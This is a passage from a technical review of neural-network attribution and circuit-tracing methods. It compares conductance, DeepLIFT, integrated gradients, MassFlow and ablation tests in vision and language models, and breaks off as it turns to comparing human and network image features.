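Kim and colleagues compared integrated gradients with several alternatives, including gradient times input, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and a method based on Shapley values. They tested the methods on ResNet-50 with 100 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, using six layers, which gave five pairs of consecutive layers. In the deletion test, they removed the earlier concepts one by one, starting with the ones each method ranked highest, and measured the best alignment with the later concept at any position. In the insertion test, they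 started with no concepts and added them in the same order. They scaled the alignment so that it equalled 1 with every concept present.

A good method should make the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly. Integrated gradients did best on both curves in all the layer pairs. Kim and colleagues present the results as curves without summary scores, so the size of its advantage is less clear than the ranking.

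The insertion curves for integrated gradients sometimes rose above 1, meaning that the later concept was more strongly present with only some of the earlier concepts than with all of them. Restoring the concepts with negative attributions brought the alignment back to 1. This is direct evidence that some earlier concepts inhibit later ones, and that the negative edges identify which ones do.

The test applies to the approximate activations, though, and the approximation is rough. Kim and colleagues report errors for eight ResNet-50 layers, ranging from 37 to 69 per cent of the length of the original activation vector. An edge can be correct for the approximation and still miss influences that the clusters don't capture. Kim and colleagues describe their graphs as a systematic way to generate plausible explanations and don't claim to have formally identified causes.

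### Transcoder attribution graphs

Transcoders, which replace a transformer's MLPs with sparse features, allow a simpler definition. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations. This is gradient times activation, with a later feature in place of the logit. That method failed in the three-unit example because of saturation, but here researchers first remove the nonlinearities. They run the network on a picture, record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and which features are active, and then hold all of these fixed. Only multiplication and addition are left between the features, and for such a network gradient times activation is exact.

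*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes the slope as a product of three parts: the direction feature $s$ adds to the token, the effect of the frozen network on that direction, and the direction feature $t$ responds to. If only a shortcut connection lies between the two features, the slope is the dot product of the two directions. For example, if $s$ has an activation of 2 and adds the direction (1, 0), and $t$ responds to the direction (0.5, 0.8), the slope is 0.5 and the edge is 1. The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constant terms, if the graph includes the transcoders' errors as extra nodes, as it does in this paper.

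The graph can't explain anything that the researchers froze. Suppose a feature for a dog's eye causes the network to attend to the patch that contains the ear. The graph shows what the ear feature passes along, but not the eye feature's role in directing attention there.

Yang and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Their transcoders are in the model's language part, which receives 256 image tokens from a separate vision encoder, so their graphs begin after much of the visual processing is done. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) built graphs inside the vision encoders of CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on pictures without captions. They averaged each feature's activation over the patches, which simplifies the graph but loses where in the picture the feature was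 active.

Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with these transcoders lowered its accuracy on Ding and colleagues' pictures only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent. Chatzoudis and colleagues often found much larger losses, but they allowed 128 active features per token. Ding and colleagues allowed 1,024, which is more than the 768 numbers the features have to reconstruct. This probably makes their graphs more faithful, but they start from a much less sparse description.

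### Following pixels forward

Paths can also be traced using only weights and activations. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, follow each pixel forward through VGG-16. They pass the pixel's value through the learned filters and, at each ReLU or pooling step, block whatever the network blocked for that picture. They can also restrict the paths to channels important for classification. For any channel, they can then find the pixels that reach it most strongly, and these pixels make up a "part" of the picture.

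Even without the restriction, the ten largest pathways in each layer mostly ran through the ten strongest channels in the pictures shown. A picture's pixels were spread over many channels in the shallow layers and concentrated in a few in the deep layers.

These path strengths aren't contributions in the sense used so far, because Lyu and colleagues add 1 to every weight so that paths grow stronger with depth. Weights of −0.2 and +0.2 become 0.8 and 1.2, so a suppressing connection can look almost as strong as a supporting one. The evidence also comes only from handwritten digits and 32 × 32 pixel photographs.

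### MassFlow on a small graph

A graph of edges still doesn't show how much of the prediction passes through each feature. Ding and colleagues calculate this with a quantity they call MassFlow. They discard all the negative edges, give the logit a MassFlow of 1, and work backwards. Each feature divides its MassFlow among the features that feed it, in proportion to the edges:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t} \frac{A_{s \to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s' \to t}}\, \mathrm{MF}(t)$$

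The sums cover positive edges only.

Consider a made-up graph for an icon that a network labels "angry". Two early features respond to red and to curves, and three later ones respond to fire, a face and a smile. The edges are:

| From | To fire | To face | To smile | To the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Curve | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fire | – | – | – | 2 |
| Face | – | – | – | 1 |
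| Smile | – | – | – | −2 |

The logit is $1 + 2 + 1 - 2 = 2$. Its positive edges add up to 4, so fire has a MassFlow of 2/4 = 0.5 and face has 0.25. Red gets 0.25 from its direct edge to the logit. It also supplies three-quarters of the input to fire, which adds $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, for a total of 0.625. Curve gets 0.125 through fire and 0.25 through face, for a total of 0.375, and smile gets 0.

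Unlike these values, signed contributions keep the negative edge. Curve contributes $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ to the logit through fire, 1 through face and −2 through smile, for a total of −0.5.

| Feature | MassFlow | Signed contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Curve | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| Fire | 0.5 | 2 |
| Face | 0.25 | 1 |
| Smile | 0 | −2 |

Removing the smile feature would double the logit, but its MassFlow is zero, and every other MassFlow would be the same without it. The error also affects the features below, so curve has more than a third of the MassFlow even though on balance it lowers the score for "angry". A frown feature that raised the logit by suppressing the smile feature would also get no MassFlow, because both edges on its route would be negative.

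The five MassFlow values add up to 1.75 rather than 1 because the credit that passes from the logit to fire and then to red counts once for fire and again for red. Ding and colleagues point out that MassFlow totals can exceed 1 for this reason. Signed contributions have the same problem, since the five values in the table add up to 3 and the logit is only 2. We can count all the credit once by adding up whole paths instead. The four positive paths in this graph carry 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which sum to 1.

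Double counting also affects comparisons between layers. Ding and colleagues found that MassFlow in CLIP was concentrated in the early and middle layers, with peaks at the first two layers and at the fifth and sixth. Credit moves backwards and can skip layers, so it has more chances to land in an early layer than in a late one. If the logit and every feature split their credit equally among all the earlier layers and the embedded picture, the first of 12 layers would have a total MassFlow of 1/2 and the last would have 1/13. The peak in the first two layers may therefore be weak evidence that those layers are important. The middle peak is more informative, because this effect alone wouldn't produce it.

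### Pruning and shortcuts

A full graph has far too many edges to read, so every published diagram leaves most of them out. The rules for choosing edges differ:

| Graph | What it describes | What it keeps | Can it show inhibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | One picture | The two strongest inputs at each step | Yes, in the scores |
| Kowal and colleagues | A category | Edges that differ significantly from 0.5 | Only as an edge below 0.5 |
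| Kim and colleagues | One picture or a few categories | The five most important concepts per category and layer, and three shared ones | Yes, in the scores |
| Yang and colleagues | One picture and prompt | Edges above a minimum absolute size | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | One picture | Positive edges only | No |

Keeping only the strongest inputs works well when a feature has just a few strong inputs. If a feature draws 1 per cent of its input from each of 100 others, a diagram of the top two shows only 2 per cent of the input but looks as tidy as one that shows most of it. Losses also compound, so a rule that keeps 90 per cent of the credit at each of five steps keeps only 59 per cent overall.

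Ding and colleagues avoid compounding by applying their threshold to whole paths, keeping those that account for the top 90 per cent of MassFlow. Under this rule, 692 of their 3,000 pictures had no paths. Their findings about paths therefore describe the other 77 per cent, which had an average of 86 paths each.

Shortcut connections affect which edges a graph needs. Kim and colleagues take their layers at the ends of ResNet-50's blocks, so no shortcut bypasses the layers they study. In a transformer, shortcuts let a feature in the first layer affect one in the tenth directly. A transcoder graph therefore needs edges between every pair of layers, like the edge from the "red" feature to the logit in the example. A graph that connected only neighbouring layers would omit that edge or wrongly route its credit through the "fire" feature.

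### One picture or a whole category

The pathway for a category can differ from the pathway for a typical picture in it. If a network recognises half of all beagles by their ears and the other half by their muzzles, the category's graph includes both routes, although no single prediction uses both. Averaging can also hide a link, because an edge with a value of +1 in half the pictures and −1 in the rest averages to zero.

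How much this matters depends on how similar the pathways for different pictures are. Lyu and colleagues plotted the strongest pathways for six pictures from one CIFAR category and found that these coincided in some of the shallow layers, while those for pictures from different categories did not. In language models, Palit and colleagues found that graphs for different prompts expressing the same concept differed at the edges but shared a core set of features, which became active early and persisted through later layers. However, Achtibat and colleagues note that different routes could activate the "animal on branch" channel. A reasonable approach is to trace pictures one at a time and then count how often each link recurs, which keeps alternative routes separate.

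### From colours to objects

The recovered pathways broadly agree with the usual view that simple visual features combine into complex ones in a hierarchy. In Kowal and colleagues' graph of VGG-16 for "tow truck", oriented patterns and brown patches in the first layer feed a concept of green and brown orientation in the second. In higher layers, wheels and asphalt feed a concept of a wheel on the road. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and one for the background, which includes roads, trees and people, and both strongly influence the category.

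This pattern held across categories. In ResNet-50, the average number of concepts fell from 10.4 in the first of four selected layers to 3.0 in the last, and the average edge weight rose from 0.41 to 0.92. In all the models, the number of links per concept fell to about two by the final layer. But part of the hierarchy comes from the method. Kowal and colleagues segment the last layer first and then subdivide its segments for each earlier layer, so early concepts have to cover smaller areas than late ones.

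Kim and colleagues' graphs show similar sequences for individual predictions. For a picture of a house finch against a grey background, a "red" concept in a low layer feeds a "bird chest" concept in a higher one, even though little of the picture is red. ResNet-50 misclassified another picture, labelled "tiger cat", as "boxer". The graph for that prediction contains two competing routes, one from striped cat parts in the lower half and one from boxer-like features in the upper half.

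Ding and colleagues looked for a further step, from objects to abstract concepts. An icon can only suggest anger, for example with a flame or a scowling face. They hypothesise that a vision transformer recognises "angry" through such concrete features, and call this metonymic, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related one. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced 3,000 of the icons, including pictures without the concept's name, pictures consisting mainly of the written name, and mixtures of the two.

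To name a feature, they correlated its activation with a language model's annotations of what each icon contained, then kept only the names that applied to the icon under study. They sorted the names into perceptual, object, abstract and textual types, and the results mostly matched human annotators' classifications. Perceptual features such as colours and shapes had the largest share of MassFlow in every layer. The shares of the other types rose gradually with depth, without a sharp switch from one type to the next.

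Not all individual paths progressed from colours to objects to concepts. Many were perceptual throughout, and others featured mostly objects throughout. For the word "bang" written in a cartoon style, one path ran from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" and "bright" to "font". Ding and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each feature's names were to the final concept. The similarity rose steadily along some paths, but along others it stayed flat, peaked early, or fell and then recovered.

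Paths that moved from perceptual to textual features formed a distinct group in CLIP, which suggests that it processes written labels and drawings through different routes. DINOv2 had similar trends from layer to layer but much weaker textual paths, as expected for a model trained without captions.

Ding and colleagues compared each concrete concept's MassFlow with how strongly its name was associated with the abstract concept's name in CLIP's training captions. The average correlation was only about 0.07. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that CLIP's paths reflect words, such as "fire" and "angry", often appearing in the same captions. However, errors in naming the features would also weaken the correlation.

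### Interventions

The most direct evidence comes from changing the features on a pathway. Kowal and colleagues picked one concept at random in each of four layers and pushed the activations away from it. Accuracy, averaged over 50 categories, fell faster than when they pushed in random directions. The concepts therefore affect the network's predictions, but because they were chosen at random, the experiment doesn't test whether the strongest links have the largest effect.

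In VGG-16, a watermark in a picture of a safe activated a group of channels that detect thin white writing. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero one after another, in order of relevance. The network could still recognise the safe without them, so the channels had helped the prediction but hadn't decided it.

Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the paths with the most flow and measured the rise in $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct concept. With their second-strongest noise, disturbing features that accounted for half the MassFlow raised $-\log p$ by more than 2, so $p$ fell to less than a seventh of its original value. With the strongest noise, $-\log p$ rose by 1.45 when they disturbed 10 per cent of the MassFlow and by 3.40 when they disturbed 90 per cent. Disturbing the same number of random features outside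 the circuit never raised it by more than 0.006.

The gap is very large, but the comparison is probably too easy. About 95 per cent of the transcoder features are inactive on a typical picture, and Ding and colleagues matched the random features to the circuit's features in number but not in activation. Equally active features from outside the circuit would have been a fairer control. The noise also disturbs the features themselves, so it can't show that one feature acts through another. Testing a link between two features requires changing the earlier feature's effect on the later one while leaving its other effects unchanged.

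In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues disabled everything except the circuit. The logit collapsed, and the circuit did no better than a random set of features of the same size. They then restored the features outside the circuit, starting with the most active. With 3 per cent restored, the logit recovered to 50 per cent of its original value, and with 4 per cent it reached 98 per cent. When they kept a random set in place of the circuit, the logit did not recover, however many outside features they restored.

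The circuit is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. Ding and colleagues call the extra 4 per cent a small complement, but the average circuit has only 162 of the transcoders' 589,824 features. If the percentage refers to all the features outside the circuit, it amounts to about 24,000 features, or roughly four-fifths of those active on a typical picture.

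## Which attribution methods find the units a prediction depends on?

Nobody has a list of the units that a real prediction depends on, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. Most tests remove some units and check whether the attributions predicted the effect. A test that removes one unit at a time can favour a different method from a test that removes fifty together.

### The 2018 conductance experiments

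Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler measures in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They used the ablation test described earlier for activation. In each of 100 pictures, they switched off ten top-ranked filters one at a time and correlated the filters' scores with the fall in the top category's logit. They repeated the experiment on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

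| Method | Correlation with ablation, ImageNet network | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The test favours gradient times activation, the apparent winner. Switching off one filter sets its activation to zero while the rest of the layer stays fixed. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of this on the prediction by assuming that the slope stays constant as the activation falls. The 0.92 therefore shows that the assumption worked well for these filters, but not that the scores divide the prediction well among them. In the three-unit example, gradient times activation and single-unit ablation gave identical scores, including zero for both ear detectors. The test also penalises conductance whenever it credits redundant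 filters that ablation misses. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement between gradient times activation and ablation is partly an artefact.

The test is more informative about the other two measures. Internal influence leaves out how far each activation moves. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute its negative correlation to this omission, because one of the missing factors was mostly negative in the sentiment network. But they apparently tested each measure on its own top ten filters, so the correlations describe different sets of filters.

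Next, they removed filters cumulatively, starting with the highest conductance, until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average. Three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten, and none more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five pictures. This is strong evidence for conductance over internal influence, but they don't report the same test for gradient times activation, which was the closer competitor.

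They also used each measure to choose filters for a new classifier. They took four sets of five categories (dog breeds, types of boat, and two random sets). For each set, they picked the filters with the highest total importance for any category in it and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy in per cent, where chance is 20.

| Method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
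|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance beat gradient times activation by 12 points with five filters and by 3 points with 20. There were only about 20 test pictures per category, so the smaller gap could be due to chance. This test doesn't have the bias of the first one. Unlike the first, though, it measures whether a filter carries information about a category, and a filter can carry information that the network doesn't use.

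In *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, Wu, Michel and Briot (2019) found that conductances also differ between right and wrong predictions. The channel with the highest average conductance for "matchstick" averaged 1.62 on pictures the network correctly gave this label, but 0.25 on pictures it mislabelled. A detector trained on the last convolutional layer's conductances separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.941 on one set of ImageNet categories, meaning it had a 94.1% chance of ranking a random error above a random correct prediction. Some of this difference may just reflect confidence, since a layer's conductances sum to the logit's rise above the baseline, and wrong predictions often have lower logits.

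### Conductance against DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a test that doesn't favour slopes in the same way. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 10 per cent of a layer's units whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and set them all to those values at once. They compared the sum of those units' contributions with how much this changed the difference between the top logit and the average logit.

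If every unit in the layer were reset to its baseline, a complete method would get this sum exactly right. Resetting only a tenth of them tests how the method divided the total among the units.

| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
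| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |

Four of the five rows show nearly the same results. The default version of DeepLIFT differs from the second row only in using the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, so that rule must account for its advantage. This makes sense, because RevealCancel averages over the orders in which positive and negative inputs are added, and this test removes many inputs at once. Using more integration steps didn't improve conductance, so its error didn't come from a rough approximation of the integral.

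The speed gap is partly due to how conductance was implemented. Ten times as many steps took only twice as long, which suggests that much of the time was overhead, and Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would make conductance faster. They also warn against concluding that gradients usually do as well as conductance, because saturation may be worse in other networks.

### When several methods coincide

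In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) extended these comparisons from channels to learned concepts. For each of ten ImageNet categories, they approximated the activations of a ResNet-50 layer as non-negative combinations of a few directions, which served as the concepts. They fed the approximation to the rest of the network and scored the concepts with eight attribution methods.

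Three tests evaluated the attribution methods. The first deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell, and the second inserted them into an empty layer. The third removed random sets of concepts and correlated the change in output with the importance of the removed concepts. On average, the methods did better on all three tests in later layers.

Fel and colleagues also proved that four methods are optimal on these tests when the concepts feed directly into a linear output layer: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one concept), and RISE, which averages the output over random combinations of concepts. As in the earlier division of a logit among learned directions, concept $i$ then contributes $u_i (v_i \cdot w^c)$ to the logit for category $c$, where $u_i$ is the concept's strength, $v_i$ is its direction, and $w^c$ is the category's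 weight vector. Deleting the concept lowers the logit by this amount regardless of which others have already been deleted, so the best order is from the largest contribution to the smallest. With a baseline of zero, the first three methods give exactly these contributions, and RISE ranks the concepts in the same order.

Other methods can get the order wrong even here. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −2, and the logit has no constant term. Deleting them in that order takes the logit from 2 to −1, then −2, then 0. Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance a concept causes, depend on the squares of the contributions (9, 1 and 4). They rank the concept contributing −2 second, so the logit goes from 2 to −1 and then up to 1. The plain gradient $v_i \cdot w^c$ ignores how strongly the concept is present, so it could rank a barely present concept first.

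These theorems apply to the last layer, where contributions were already exact, so they don't help with the harder cases. In earlier layers the four methods can disagree, and the choice between them has to rest on experiments, such as Kim and colleagues' tests of links between layers, which favoured integrated gradients. The tests also apply to the approximation, which had a relative error of 0.57 in ResNet-50's last layer, so a method can rank the concepts perfectly even when the concepts miss much of what the network used.

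### Recent tests in language models

The most recent comparisons of hidden features come mainly from language models. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a film review's sentiment from these features, and attributed the probes' outputs to the features. They then increased each of 116 features in the language model itself and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

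For the nonlinear probe, the rankings from Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.28, 0.28 and 0.20, respectively, with the size of the measured effects. Their correlations with the signed effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, which isn't surprising because they share many assumptions.

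The low correlations with the effects are harder to interpret because the attributions explain a probe, but the interventions changed the language model, which may not use the same features as the probe. A fairer test would attribute the same output that the intervention measures.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the sentiment word instead, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance. Deleting a word leaves the features it activated with little activation to attribute a contribution to, which may explain the difference.

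*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares methods on a model's own predictions. It ranks attention heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, then progressively ablates or restores the top-ranked ones. The paper's proposed method outperformed gradients and activation-based rankings.

### Activations the network has never met

Most of these tests judge attribution methods by ablation, but removing units can put a layer into a state that no picture produces. The output may then change because the later layers work poorly on that state, rather than because they depended on the removed units.

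The replacement value matters even when it doesn't make the network behave strangely. Suppose a channel's activation is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and each unit of activation adds 1 to a logit. On a picture where the activation is 6, replacing it with zero lowers the logit by 6, while replacing it with the average lowers the logit by 1. The channel adds at least 4 to the logit on every picture, so most of the 6 isn't specific to this one.

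*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and lists several alternatives. Mean ablation uses the unit's average value over other inputs, resample ablation uses its value on a contrasting input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that least harms the model's performance. None of these is right for every question, so it is best to repeat the ablation with two or three of them and trust the results that agree across them.

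*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test for methods that rank pixels by importance. The researcher deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on such pictures, a fall should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. Many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

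In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace much of this result to the sign of the attributions. Deleting pixels in order from highest score to lowest leaves the strongly negative pixels in place. These pixels often lie on the object too, because they are evidence for a similar category, so the new network can learn to recognise the object from them.

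Their alternative keeps the highest-ranked pixels and deletes the rest. They also adjust only the final layer of the original network instead of training a new one. Using a tenth of the training pictures and a tenth of the passes through them makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. They scored each method by the gap in accuracy between keeping its top pixels and removing them. On ResNet-50, the gap was 21.5 for integrated gradients, 13.0 for gradient times input, and 2.8 for plain gradients.

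Cai and colleagues justify the new test partly by the fact that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory predicts, so this ranking is only weak evidence for integrated gradients. Their result for Swin-T, a vision transformer, is more informative because it went against that expectation, with a gap of only 3.3 for integrated gradients.

They suggest that the path from the black image may lie mostly where the output is saturated, or that contributions may cancel. For example, if the output is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slopes are zero along the whole path and both inputs get zero attribution, although changing either one alone would change the output. Averaging over noisy paths raised the gap to about 30 on both networks. Conductance follows the same path, so it could well have the same problem in transformers.

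Retraining has other problems. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that a heat map's blurriness biases its score. Retraining also doesn't suit hidden units, because a new network can learn the missing feature in other units. The test would then show whether a network can work without the feature, rather than whether the original network relied on it.

### Redundant units

Tests that ablate one unit at a time give low scores to any method that credits redundant units, such as the two ear detectors. Retraining doesn't solve this, because accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. Removing units in groups helps if the redundant units are in the same group. In principle, Shapley values cover all the groups. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes Neuron Shapley, which estimates Shapley values for neurons by zero ablation to capture interactions such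 as redundancy.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a related limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When input features are correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (ranking every feature). Two equally good models may rely on the same two features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking has to differ between the models. They found such instability in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

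One recommendation is to average importance over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the order keeps changing. That is good advice for someone who wants to know which features matter for a task, but it's less relevant to explaining one network's prediction. If two networks rely on different features, their attributions should differ.

### Random weights

A unit's contribution depends on how later layers use its output, so the contribution should change when those layers change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test attribution methods. They replaced trained networks' weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after.

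Heat maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation was also the method that did best on VGG16 when Gu and colleagues covered the peak of each heat map. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the sizes of the attributions still traced the outline of a bird, because both methods multiply by the input image, but the signs lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random.

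Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a similar insensitivity in layer-wise relevance propagation and several related methods, whose explanations didn't depend on the parameters of later layers. Of the methods they tested, only DeepLIFT was an exception. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that, for one newer relevance method, randomising the last three layers of VGG16 left the ranking of pixels almost unchanged.

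This matters even more for hidden units than for pixels, because a method that ignores the later layers can't distinguish a feature the network uses from one it only detects. Activation fails the test by definition, since the layers after a unit don't affect its activation in an ordinary feedforward network.

There are good objections to the randomization tests that some methods failed, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a heat map of pure noise would pass, because two noisy maps never look alike. This favors gradients, which are noisy. When they blurred parts of pictures instead, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation predicted the effect on the output better than gradients or integrated gradients did.

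They also show that randomising weights changes a network less than one might think. Large activations tend to still have large effects after passing through random layers, and in ResNet-34 shortcuts carry information around a randomised layer, so the logits before and after randomisation remain correlated. A faithful explanation should therefore stay partly the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the picture contains two objects and only one determines the label.

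So the test can detect a method that ignores the later layers, but it can't rank the methods that pass, because a map that changes more isn't necessarily more accurate.

### What complete methods can't reveal

Completeness doesn't guarantee that a feature's contribution shows how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activation is 0 on the baseline and 1 on the picture. In one network, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the activation increases, and keeps rising after that. In another, the output rises from 0 to 1.1 at an activation of 0.9, then falls to 1 at an activation of 1 and keeps falling. Every complete method gives the unit a contribution of 1 in both networks, but a slightly higher activation would raise the output in the first and lower it in the second.

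Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the picture, such as rising and falling. If the network could be flexible enough elsewhere, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee telling the two apart better than guessing:

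$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases. The proof keeps the network's behaviour fixed near the picture and changes it farther away until both cases have the same attribution.

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

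*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats completeness as too restrictive and builds a framework that requires only linearity. I don't think the theorems justify giving up completeness altogether.

A contribution measured from a baseline describes how the output got from its baseline value to its present one. The theorems instead concern small changes near the picture, for which the gradient is reliable if the changes are small enough.

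For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example, detecting whether a network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs. A single hidden unit is much easier to check because a researcher can vary its activation directly and rerun only the later layers. The theorems probably also apply to a hidden layer treated as the input to the rest of the network, but not to a last layer that feeds a linear output.

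### Choosing a method

Sarpong and Commey note that complete methods always pass a test that checks only the total, so such a test can't be used to choose between them. To explain one prediction, a reasonable procedure is to rank a layer's units with DeepLIFT or conductance, then ablate the top-ranked ones, singly and together, using more than one replacement value. In the table, a pass is one forward or backward run of the network.

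| Method | Best use | Cost | Shows sign? | Complete? | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Finding which features are present | One forward pass | No, after a ReLU | No | Ignores the later layers |
| Gradient | Predicting the effect of a very small change | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | No | Saturation; larger changes |
| Gradient × activation | Quick estimate of single-unit ablation | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | Only if the later layers are linear | Saturation; overshoots just above a threshold |
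| Internal influence | Finding which units the output is sensitive to over many inputs | One forward and one backward pass per input | Yes, for sensitivity | No | Wrong size or sign if read as a contribution |
| Conductance | Dividing one prediction among a layer's units | Ten or more forward and backward passes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the baseline; effects can cancel along the path |
| DeepLIFT | The same, for many pictures | Two forward passes and one backward | Yes | Yes | Depends on the baseline and on how the network splits its calculation into layers |
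| Relevance propagation | Following one channel's inputs down through the layers | One forward and one backward pass | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule and the biases | Some rules ignore the later layers' weights |
| Shapley values | Sharing credit among redundant or cooperating units | Very many forward passes | Yes | Yes | Unrealistic combinations of activations; sampling error |
| Single-unit ablation | Checking whether the network needs a unit | One forward pass per unit | Yes | No | Misses redundant units; depends on the replacement value |
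| Group ablation | Checking whether the network needs a set of units | One forward pass per set | Yes, for the set | No | Doesn't divide credit within the set; can create unfamiliar states |

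## Do networks and people rely on the same parts of an image?

Attribution methods need a network's weights, or at least the ability to run it on thousands of altered images. Researchers can't compute gradients through a person, so to find out which parts of an image people rely on, they either hide parts of it and check whether recognition gets worse, or ask people to point out what matters. Each approach has a bias, and some of these biases could by themselves make people and networks appear to differ.

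### Hiding parts at random

One of the older techniques produces a classification image. The researcher adds random noise to a picture, asks someone to choose between two categories, such as "cat" and "dog", and repeats this many times with new noise. Subtracting the average noise for "dog" answers from the average for "cat" answers gives a map of where extra light or darkness made the person more likely to answer "cat". Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, write that techniques of this kind typically take thousands of trials per person, even for objects that vary little in shape, such as faces. They consider such techniques impractical for ordinary photographs, in which objects differ in shape, position and lighting.

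The Bubbles method covers the picture except for a few soft-edged round holes in random places. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour (2017), in *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, applied it to people and to AlexNet. On each trial, a person saw one of two cars for 50 milliseconds through 10 to 25 holes and pressed a key to say which car it was. The software adjusted the number of holes to keep each person right about 75 per cent of the time. The map of useful regions is

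$$D(p) = \frac{\sum_{t\ \text{correct}} b_t(p)}{\sum_{t} b_t(p)}$$

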